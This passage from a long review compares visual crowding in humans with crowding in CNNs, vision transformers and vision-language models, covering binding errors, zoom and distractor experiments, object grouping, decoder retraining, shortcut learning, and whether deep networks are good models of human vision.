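These failures are a poor guide to current models. In early 2026, Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, listed BlindTest scores of 96.7% to 97.0% for three of its Qwen3.5 models. It also listed 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 79.5% for the older Qwen3-VL-235B and 75.8% for GPT-5-mini. Qwen's own scores rose by 17 points between two generations, so the models' general design probably doesn't prevent success. Some of the gain may come from training on similar pictures, since the test images and the code that draws them have been public since 2024.

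There seem to be no published BlindTest scores for the leading models of late 2026. Those models still make many errors on other visual tasks. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 tasks of intuitive visual reasoning, and 6.6% without the pictures. One task is to decide whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director. This requires judging space and bodies, so a model could fail for reasons unrelated to clutter.

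Some failures reported later occur when the relevant parts of an image are far apart. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* tested whether models could combine evidence from separate parts of a picture, for example by following a long contour. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 barely beat guessing on two versions of the tasks, although similar models had done well on earlier tests with simple shapes.

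Performance in a dense display can also depend on what fills it. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 transcribe grids of 225 cells. The model classified 90.6% of the cells correctly when text symbols marked the filled ones, but did far worse when the filled cells were plain squares. Gridlines hardly helped. Both versions had the same number of cells, so density alone can't explain the difference, which may come from the model's much greater exposure to text.

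### Many objects and the binding problem

When an image contains several objects, some errors may come from assigning a feature to the wrong object. For example, a system shown a green square and a red circle could report a red square if it registers the colors and shapes without keeping track of which go together. Psychologists call the problem of matching features to objects the *binding problem*. People make such errors when they have to answer too quickly to attend to the objects one at a time.

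*Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on visual search, with 4 to 50 distractors in each picture. In the easy version, all four models found a green circle among red ones with perfect accuracy, however many distractors there were. In the hard version, the target was a green L among red L's and green T's, so no single feature identified it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew.

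Adding objects to a picture also leaves less space between them, so crowding could explain part of the fall. The perfect scores in the easy version don't rule this out, even though those pictures filled up in the same way. The easy version only requires the model to detect that something green is present, and crowding doesn't impair detection.

A second experiment tested binding more directly. The models had to describe scenes, and Campbell's team counted the *feature triplets* in each one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet because two of them share a colour and two share a shape. A model that mixes up their features could report a yellow X. The models made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets. This is good evidence that shared features matter, as binding predicts. However, objects that share features also look alike, and crowding in people is worse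 when the flankers resemble the target, so crowding could also explain the errors. To separate the two explanations, one would have to keep the objects the same and change only the gaps between them.

The counting results fit the binding account less well. Accuracy dropped sharply once there were six or more objects, and was lowest when every object had the same colour and shape. If every object is a red circle, the model can't assign a colour to the wrong shape. Campbell and colleagues attribute the result to broader interference, in which similar objects compete for the same part of the model's representation. On this explanation, the model has difficulty keeping identical objects apart, which is closer to crowding than putting a colour on the wrong shape is.

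People given enough time can search a display object by object, which increases their reaction time. Campbell's team had no good equivalent of reaction time for a model and measured only accuracy. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) uses the number of tokens in a model's written reasoning as a substitute for reaction time.

### Too few pixels, interference or unused information?

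A model may give a wrong answer about a small object in a busy picture for several reasons, the simplest being the object's size. Li and colleagues showed models letters, shapes and objects from 4 to 48 pixels across. Recognition improved with size and levelled off at around 12 pixels, which is less than the width of a typical patch. Models still counted and ordered the objects unreliably at larger sizes, so those errors can't all be due to a lack of visible detail.

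Ge's team collected 2,753 cases in which one of three open models answered wrongly about a picture, then correctly after a zoom into the relevant part. A zoom removes the surroundings and gives the target more tokens at once, and it may also reveal pixels that were lost when the model shrank the picture. The team tested remedies that need less computation, one at a time, and repeated each on a random part of the picture to see how often it worked by chance.

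The table gives results for two sets of questions about details in photographs, including only photographs that the model had shrunk to half their pixels or fewer. Each range covers the three models.

| Second look at the target region | Errors fixed | Fixed using a random region |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the tokens the model already had | 4–9% | 1–4% |
| Cover everything outside the region | 23–38% | 9–15% |
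| Add a crop of the region at the same size | 20–27% | 2–4% |
| Add the same crop, enlarged, with no new detail | 65–74% | 1–2% |

Enlarging pixels that the model had already received fixed most of the errors. A minority required new detail from the original picture, and this share was larger when the model had shrunk the picture more. When the model kept one pixel in 17, 23% to 50% of the errors required new detail, depending on the set of questions. When it kept one in four, 12% to 23% did. Even at full resolution, where zooming in reveals nothing new, zooming in raised the accuracy of two of the models by 11 to 15 points on one set of questions.

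Covering the surroundings is the remedy closest to removing flankers, and it helped less than enlargement did. But this result probably underestimates interference from close neighbours, because the researchers left a margin visible around each target equal to half its longer side. Enlargement also widens every gap inside the crop. It could work because the target was too small or because the target had shared a token with its neighbour, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

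The low success of repeated tokens is compatible with the BlindTest result, in which decoders recovered nearly all the information from the tokens. A decoder is trained to extract information from the tokens for one task, while giving a language model the same tokens twice does not train it to use them better. Its failure with repeated tokens is therefore weak evidence that the detail was missing.

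Irrelevant objects can also lower accuracy when they are not near the target, or even in the same image. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) gave three open models a question about one image along with up to five unrelated images. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one extra image and 13.3 with five. Five plain black images of the same size lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so most of the loss came from the content of the extra images rather than the longer input.

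Little of this drop in Qwen2.5-VL, the model they examined most closely, came from choosing the wrong image. Telling the model which image to use recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost, while removing the other images after it had chosen correctly restored its accuracy in full. Blocking the model's connections from the unrelated images to the text in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of the errors and introduced errors in 5% of the correct answers. Blocking connections between images corrected only 10% of the errors and introduced errors in 57% of the correct answers. The interference evidently took place largely in the language model's representation of the text, where distance in the picture has no obvious role, so a pooling window in the encoder can't explain it.

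The meaning of the extra objects also mattered when they were in the same picture as the target. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, used an image generator to insert one to four objects into photographs that each had a single main subject. Adding more objects or larger ones lowered accuracy. A bird cage had little or no effect on accuracy when the subject was a bird, but lowered it more when the subject was a vehicle, because a cage suggests the wrong label. The models' errors seem more like the result of a misleading clue than of the visual similarity that affects people, and a prompt to concentrate on the target's own features reduced them. The study didn't control how far the added objects were from the target, so it measures the effect of clutter in general.

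All these experiments on zooming and distractors used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The relative importance of the causes they identified may be quite different in larger models.

### Grouping patches into objects

If people escape crowding by grouping the flankers apart from the target, networks that group well are the most promising place to look for uncrowding. Some transformers now group parts of photographs much as people do. Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* by placing two dots on a photograph. Seventy-two students kept their eyes on the central dot and said whether the other dot, about 3 or 6 degrees away, was on the same object. Each photograph contained two overlapping objects, so the students had to separate things that were next to each other.

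The students were correct 90% of the time. For the networks, the researchers trained a small decoder on the features at the two dots, using about 30,000 other examples. The best networks were *self-supervised*, meaning they had learned from pictures without labels. In the DINO method, a network learns to produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture.

| Network | Training | Correct |
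|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | Self-supervised, large collection | 91.9% |
| DINOv2 transformer | Self-supervised, large collection | 89.0% |
| ConvNext, a CNN | Taught to imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| MAE transformer | Self-supervised, fills in hidden patches | 80.7% |
| First DINO transformer | Self-supervised, smaller collection | 76.5% |
| Two transformers | Labelled pictures | 70.6–72.2% |
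| Two ConvNexts | Labelled pictures | 60.0–67.4% |

A network can score near 90% without being human-like, so the team also used the networks to predict how long people took to answer each question. The networks ranked in largely the same order as before, with the DINOv3 transformer first. Its grouping of the patches reflected which cases people find hard.

Training seems to matter more than architecture here, as it did for uncrowding in VGG19. The CNN that had learned from a DINOv3 transformer did far better than transformers trained on labels, but the training sets also differed in size, which could explain some of the gap. Adeli and colleagues therefore further trained the label-trained transformers to match a self-supervised network's pattern of similarity between patches. This brought the transformers' grouping closer to people's, which is stronger evidence for the effect of training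 than the ranking of the networks.

*From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) also found that a network's sensitivity to the overall arrangement of a picture depends on its training task. Transformers and ConvNeXts that had learned to fill in hidden patches were sensitive to arrangement, but further training to classify objects weakened this considerably. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 networks on pairs of images made from the same pieces in different arrangements. Self-supervised transformers and those trained to match images with text were among the best. High-scoring networks depended on long-range attention and failed when the researchers limited how far it could reach.

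None of this shows whether such a network would identify a vernier's offset more accurately among seven squares than inside one. Grouping patches by object is a coarse task, and a vernier's offset can be much smaller than a patch, so a network might group the squares perfectly and still lose the information about the offset.

### The missing spacing experiment

The closest thing to a spacing experiment is *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), which used whole pages of text. It tested 192 combinations of resolution and layout, including different gaps between characters and between lines. Denser text led to more reading errors. But the study had no single target, and its measure of density is the number of lines of text within one patch, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a neighbour at a given distance. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that people could read broken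 characters and overlapping words that vision-language models couldn't. Overlap hides parts of the target, so this isn't crowding either.

Biscione and colleagues supply crowding displays for others to use, but did not test networks on them in the March 2026 version of their paper. They tested 15 networks, six of them transformers, on nine of their 30 experiments. The closest to crowding was the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change the apparent size of a central one, and the results were mixed. Arslan and colleagues measured a critical spacing in 2026, but in a convolutional network rather than a transformer.

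A proper test of a transformer would need to keep the letters the same, vary the gaps and the eccentricity, and shift the whole display by a few pixels at a time. The shifts are needed because a critical spacing measured at one position might not hold at the next. For example, two 10-pixel-wide letters set 4 pixels apart span 24 pixels. On a grid of 16-pixel patches, they occupy two or three patches across depending on their position, and the edge of a patch may run between them or through one of them.

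## What do the failures reveal about learned features on unfamiliar images?

Features that a network has learned from photographs or lone letters often stop working when flankers appear. Most crowding experiments can't explain why, because two faults can lead to the same wrong answer. The network may lose information about the target between the pixels and its last layer, or the information may survive and the classifier may misread it because its training included no flankers.

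Retraining only the decoder can separate these faults. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, trains a new decoder on crowded images with known answers, and tests it on other crowded images. Suppose that the original decoder names 97% of lone targets and 35% of crowded ones, and that the new decoder names 80% of the crowded ones. (These numbers are invented.) The total drop of 62 points then splits into

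misread: 80 − 35 = 45 points

not recovered: 97 − 80 = 17 points.

Lost information can't explain the 45 points, because the new decoder answered correctly using the unchanged network. It could explain the 17 points, but so could a poor decoder. The experiment also needs a control in which a decoder gets the same amount of extra training on lone targets. Otherwise, some of the 45 points might come from longer training rather than from practice with flankers.

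### Why a weak decoder overstates the loss

Suppose a target leans right or left (*s* = +1 or −1) beside a black or white flanker (*f* = +1 or −1). One unit in the network outputs *s* × *f*, and another outputs *f*. A white flanker therefore reverses the first unit's signal, somewhat as diamonds reversed the vernier signal in ResNet50. A linear decoder adds the two outputs with fixed weights and compares the sum with a threshold. It gets at most three of the four combinations of target and flanker right, whatever its weights and threshold. A decoder that can multiply the outputs gets all four right, since *s* × *f* × *f* = *s*. A researcher who tried only the linear decoder would therefore wrongly report that the network had lost information about which way the target leans.

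The contour experiments of Doshi and colleagues had a similar result. In an AlexNet trained only on photographs, linear decoders detected hidden contours more accurately from the deeper layers than from the early ones. The deeper layers receive only what the early ones pass on, so the early layers must have held that information in a form the linear decoders couldn't use. Of two newer networks tested without fine-tuning, ResNet-50 peaked at about 69% accuracy and a vision transformer at 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers acknowledge that the transformer's decoder may have had too little training data or poor settings.

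In their study of fragmented objects, Lonnqvist and colleagues compared networks' original answers with those of new linear decoders, each trained on just 120 images, ten for each kind of object. According to the curves they fitted, people named about 83% of the objects when all the fragments were present. The networks averaged about 15% with their original classifiers and 44% with new decoders, although the two averages cover somewhat different sets of networks. Retraining recovered about 29 points and left the networks about 38 points below people. The small training set may explain some of the remaining gap. The last layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image, and a decoder trained on only 120 images can easily pick up accidental patterns in them.

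A very powerful decoder creates the opposite problem. It could learn to recognise the target by itself, even from raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about the network's features. One safeguard is to attach the same decoder to an untrained network and see how much worse it does.

### What each crowding experiment can establish

The crowding experiments differ in which parts of the system had any training with flankers, and this limits what their results can establish.

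| Experiment | Training with flankers | What the result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (Volokitin and colleagues) and letters (Lonnqvist and colleagues) learned alone | None | The network and its classifier together fail among flankers | Whether the target's features survived |
| Digits learned in triplets (Volokitin and colleagues) | Whole network | The design can learn the trained layout | Whether the old features would have been enough, since the filters changed too |
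| Verniers in AlexNet and ResNet50 (Doerig and colleagues) | Decoder only, with flankers beside the vernier | What the decoder learned doesn't carry over to verniers inside flankers | Whether a decoder trained on verniers inside flankers would succeed |
| Verniers in fine-tuned VGG19 (Doshi and colleagues) | Whole network, with flankers beside the vernier | The design can support uncrowding | Whether training on photographs had already supplied the features |
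| Crowded verniers in AlexNet (Doshi and colleagues) | Direct training on the crowded displays | AlexNet didn't learn the task even with practice | Whether its first layer destroyed the offset or the training was inadequate |

The decoders that Doerig and colleagues used were not especially weak. Each had a hidden layer, with 512 units for AlexNet and 64 for ResNet50, so it could combine features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. The team chose 64 because it worked better on crowded displays, which if anything favoured the network. The more serious limitation is that the decoders were not trained on verniers inside shapes, so scores at chance don't prove that the network lost the information.

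AlexNet's failure after direct training is the best evidence of a real loss, but it comes from only one architecture. The clearest evidence of misreading comes from vision-language models, where linear decoders could detect whether two circles touched but the complete models often couldn't. None of the CNN experiments in the table retrained only the decoder on crowded displays, so nobody yet knows how much of their drop in accuracy comes from loss and how much from misreading.

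### What counts as a fair comparison

Most of the tested networks had never seen a target among flankers, whereas the people had spent their lives reading words and finding things on shelves. In their 2021 paper on comparative biology, Lonnqvist and colleagues describe three remedies that the psychologist Chaz Firestone has proposed for unfair comparisons. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For crowding, researchers could train networks on varied clutter. They could also teach people unfamiliar characters one at a time and then test them with those characters side by side, which nobody in the network studies has done.

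Experience with photographs doesn't seem to make up for the missing clutter. The researchers report that in the letter experiment, flankers did more harm to networks that started with weights learned from ImageNet than to those that started with random weights. One possible reason is that each ImageNet picture has a single label, so a network can do well without learning which features belong to which object. Photographers also tend to choose clear views, and according to the study of fragmented objects, internet photographs show fewer partly hidden objects than people see in daily life.

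*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) offers a checklist for such studies. Researchers should isolate the property they want to test, match the conditions for people and machines, and avoid assuming that a mechanism that works is the only one that could. They should also state where their conclusion applies, test it there, and guard against judging machines from a human point of view.

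The letter experiment does not isolate any one property well, because its networks differ in several ways at once. The published comparison also mixes sharp and blurred images. The small network's 97% accuracy on lone letters came from sharp images, because its accuracy was close to chance with simulated peripheral blur. DenseNet-121's main tests used blurred images. Blur can't explain why DenseNet-121 was more robust, since it generally did even better on sharp images, but any of the other differences could. The capsule study isolated its mechanism better because it used matched control networks.

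Funke's team also shows how researchers can mistake a helpful mechanism for a necessary one. In 2018, Junkyung Kim and colleagues found that feedforward networks struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, while a version with attention succeeded. Other researchers took this as evidence that the task requires feedback. But Kim's networks had at most six layers. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the same family of puzzles, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 training images, while Kim's team had used a million. VGG19 was likewise a counterexample to the argument that feedforward networks can't produce uncrowding.

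A match between people and networks can mislead in the same way. In the letter experiment, horizontal flankers impaired recognition more than vertical ones, as radial flankers do in people. But the inner horizontal flanker was more harmful than the outer one, which is the opposite of the usual pattern in people. The networks' apparent radial effect may therefore have a different cause, such as the inner flanker being less blurred.

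Choosing test images by what people can recognise can bias a comparison between people and machines. Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped photographs until people could only just recognise them, then cropped them slightly further. On a scale from 0 to 1, human accuracy dropped by 0.71 and the machines' by only 0.14. Ullman's team concluded that the machines lacked features critical for human recognition. Funke's group repeated the procedure with a network choosing the crops, and its confidence in the right label dropped by 0.99. The network was as sensitive as people to losing a small part of the picture, but it relied on different parts.

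Rows of squares around a vernier could raise the same problem, since vision scientists settled on them by testing people, and some other arrangement might help a network. Bornet's team partly addressed this by running an automatic search on each model that used the model's own results to determine the display, but the search kept the number of flankers fixed. A search that could also add and remove flankers would test whether extra ones ever help a given network.

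### Shortcuts and local features

A network may fail on unfamiliar images because it learned a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training images but isn't the one its designers had in mind. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, "green background" is a shortcut for "cow". Unfamiliar images can expose the shortcut, while ordinary test images don't because they come from the same source as the training images.

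Funke's team thoroughly tested one example, the task of telling closed outlines from open ones. Each image contained a main outline of three to nine straight lines, which was either closed or had a gap, and several shorter open figures around it. People identified the closed outline 88% of the time, and a ResNet-50 trained on the task scored 99.95%. The team then changed the images in 15 ways without retraining the network. It still did well with moderately sized curvy outlines and with images that had no surrounding figures, but it fell to near chance when the lines became thicker or changed colour. People were still right 91% of the time when the lines were white instead of black. The network's high score on the original images may therefore not mean that it had learned what "closed" means.

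To find a possible shortcut, the researchers used BagNet-33, a variant of ResNet-50 whose units each receive a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels. It cannot follow an outline around the image, yet it reached almost 90% accuracy. Its decisions depended largely on loose ends. A gap in the main outline often left a loose end on a short line, but every line in the surrounding figures was at least 32 pixels long, so a loose end on a short line indicated a gap in the main outline.

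This shortcut could solve the task, but the ordinary ResNet-50 didn't necessarily use it. When the researchers added some short lines to the surrounding figures as well, BagNet-33 failed and ResNet-50 still did well.

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, which score each small patch of an image separately for every possible label and then combine the scores, ignoring where the patches were. According to Doerig and colleagues, BagNets classified ImageNet photographs almost as well as networks that used whole images. High accuracy on photographs therefore does not prove that a network has learned how the parts of an object fit together. Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested this more directly in 2018 by changing either the local edges of objects or their overall shape. Local changes that hardly affected people's recognition impaired the networks', while disrupting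 the overall shape had little effect on the labels the networks gave.

Flankers did a lot of harm in the letter experiment even from far away, as they would in a pure BagNet, but VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 didn't make the errors expected of one. A pure BagNet relies only on local features and counts a flanker's patches as much as the target's wherever they are, so distance matters only when both letters fall within one patch. Such a network should often name the flanker, since that letter has as much evidence in its favour as the target. But in the two networks' errors, the flanker was ahead of any other wrong letter by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. The researchers didn't report this analysis for the small network, in which flankers had interfered from the greatest distance.

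Training images can influence crowding in ways unrelated to letters. Besides letters, the networks in that experiment learned to recognise ruins and neighbourhoods, and the upper part of those pictures contained little useful detail. DenseNet-121 named 95% of targets with a flanker in the upper half of the image and 89% with one in the lower half. The difference disappeared in another copy trained with the scenes upside down. The researchers suggest that the network had become more sensitive to regions that were usually informative. The evidence is suggestive, but it depends on one retrained copy, whose accuracy among flankers was only about 60%. The flipped scenes don't obviously explain that drop, which is much larger than the original difference between the upper and lower halves. Flipping the scenes also removed the bias without reversing it.

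Newer networks depend less on local texture, at least in some tests. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* that some now rely on shape rather than texture about as much as people do. In the 2025 study of fragmented objects, networks that gained more from line segments than from dots also tended to be more robust to distorted photographs, with a correlation of 0.67 across 50 networks. Larger training sets could have improved both abilities.

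In results from 2026, some self-supervised transformers grouped parts of photographs much as people do, but Claude Opus 4.6 struggled to transcribe grids of plain squares. Recent models' features cover much more of the visual world than AlexNet's did, but the models can still fail on simple patterns that were rare or unimportant in their training.

### Are deep networks good models of human vision?

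Crowding is part of the evidence in a wider dispute over whether deep networks are the best models of biological vision. They are commonly described that way, mainly because they classify photographs accurately and predict people's errors and brain activity well. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) reject this description in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, arguing that a network can make good predictions while working quite differently from the brain. They think a model should explain experiments in which researchers change one thing at a time to test a hypothesis.

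A related complaint is that researchers seldom try hard to prove these models wrong. Critics quoted in Error Statistics' blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) partly blame peer review, which they think rewards studies that emphasise similarities between networks and people. The post describes a network that appeared to classify objects as people did until researchers swapped the upper and lower parts, which changed people's answers but not the network's.

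Crowding gives the critics a strong example. Psychologists have varied spacing, size, similarity and the number of flankers separately, and ordinary CNNs differ from people on several of these. Crowding can also separate models that score alike on other tests. The 2021 paper on comparative biology notes that networks of very different designs, including the feedforward VGG-19 and the recurrent CORnet-S, get similar results on Brain-Score. This set of benchmarks compares networks with brain recordings and behaviour. But uncrowding distinguished capsule networks from alternatives trained the same way. The paper concludes that crowding rules out certain types of network as models of human vision, not deep networks in general.

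Wichmann and colleagues agree with Bowers that some praise of networks was exaggerated, and they include crowding and uncrowding in their own list of failures. But they say any such list describes networks only at one point in time. For example, networks used to be far less robust than people to distorted images, and some now match or outperform people. They are not surprised that a network trained to label still photographs fails at psychology laboratory tasks. They also ask why critics single out deep networks when, for many of these tasks, no earlier model that works from images succeeds either.

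The history of uncrowding supports the snapshot argument, since the VGG19 counterexample came only five years after the claim it refuted. The argument about missing rivals is weaker here because LAMINART, which doesn't learn from photographs, reproduced uncrowding in most of the categories tested. But LAMINART can't recognise everyday objects, so no single model yet does both well.

Other replies to Bowers propose different remedies. Summerfield and Thompson (2023), in *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, would keep deep learning but design images and tasks closer to the problems vision evolved to solve, such as understanding scenes and preparing actions. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) calls for better learning algorithms as well as better data. Slagter (2023) argues that human perception is active and guided from the top down, so feeding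 images to a blank network is the wrong starting point.

Crowding only partly fits Slagter's argument. Outside the laboratory, a person who can't identify something in the periphery can look directly at it, which an ordinary CNN can't do. But the standard experiment uses displays too brief for an eye movement, and people still benefit from extra squares. Active looking therefore can't explain this difference between people and CNNs, although expectations and attention might.

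Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that improvements in networks' image recognition no longer bring better models of the brain, although some researchers had hoped they would. They compared networks' accuracy on ImageNet with how well they predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late visual area involved in recognising objects. Predictions improved until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, the best predictions got worse. Similarly, in a second set of recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 network from a family that outperforms people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

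Their third comparison was between the features that people and networks use. People marked the parts of photographs they considered important for recognition, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. A ResNet50 trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to its images agreed most with people. More accurate networks agreed less, partly because they used backgrounds and watermarks. Training networks to rely on the regions people had marked also made them better at predicting the neurons. Linsley and colleagues therefore blame the goals and data of current training, and still think deep networks can model vision.

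In the study of fragmented objects, more training data brought networks closer to people. That does not necessarily contradict this result, because the two studies measured different things. A network can approach human accuracy on fragments while relying on different parts of the image than people do. It can also predict neurons' responses to photographs but fail on fragments.

None of the three comparisons by Linsley and colleagues involved crowding, but crowding shows why a network that performs better isn't necessarily a better model of human vision. A perfect recogniser would name every letter however close its neighbours were, which people can't do, so it would be an inaccurate model of human vision. The rise in BlindTest scores is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to read diagrams, but it isn't evidence that the model sees them as people do.

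By contrast, Doshi and colleagues argue that a network's default behaviour understates what it can do. Displays from psychology experiments look nothing like photographs, so a pretrained network may have trouble representing them at all. Fine-tuning may remove that obstacle and reveal an ability to group. If so, overcoming the unfamiliarity of the images might be enough to produce human-like grouping, without any practice on the task.

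How much this matters depends on the claim being tested. The VGG19 result addresses the claim about what feedforward networks can do. The claim that a network trained on photographs is already a good model of adult vision should be judged by the network's behaviour before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might also have created the ability instead of revealing it.

Retraining only the decoder would help decide between these readings. VGG19's original features gave chance accuracy among flankers, but the linear decoder had never trained on a vernier inside a shape. Researchers could leave the network unchanged, train a stronger decoder on verniers inside single shapes, and test it on rows of three, five and seven shapes. If accuracy rose with the number of shapes, the network had already learned most of what it needed from photographs. If accuracy stayed at chance even with one shape, fine-tuning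 probably had to build new features.
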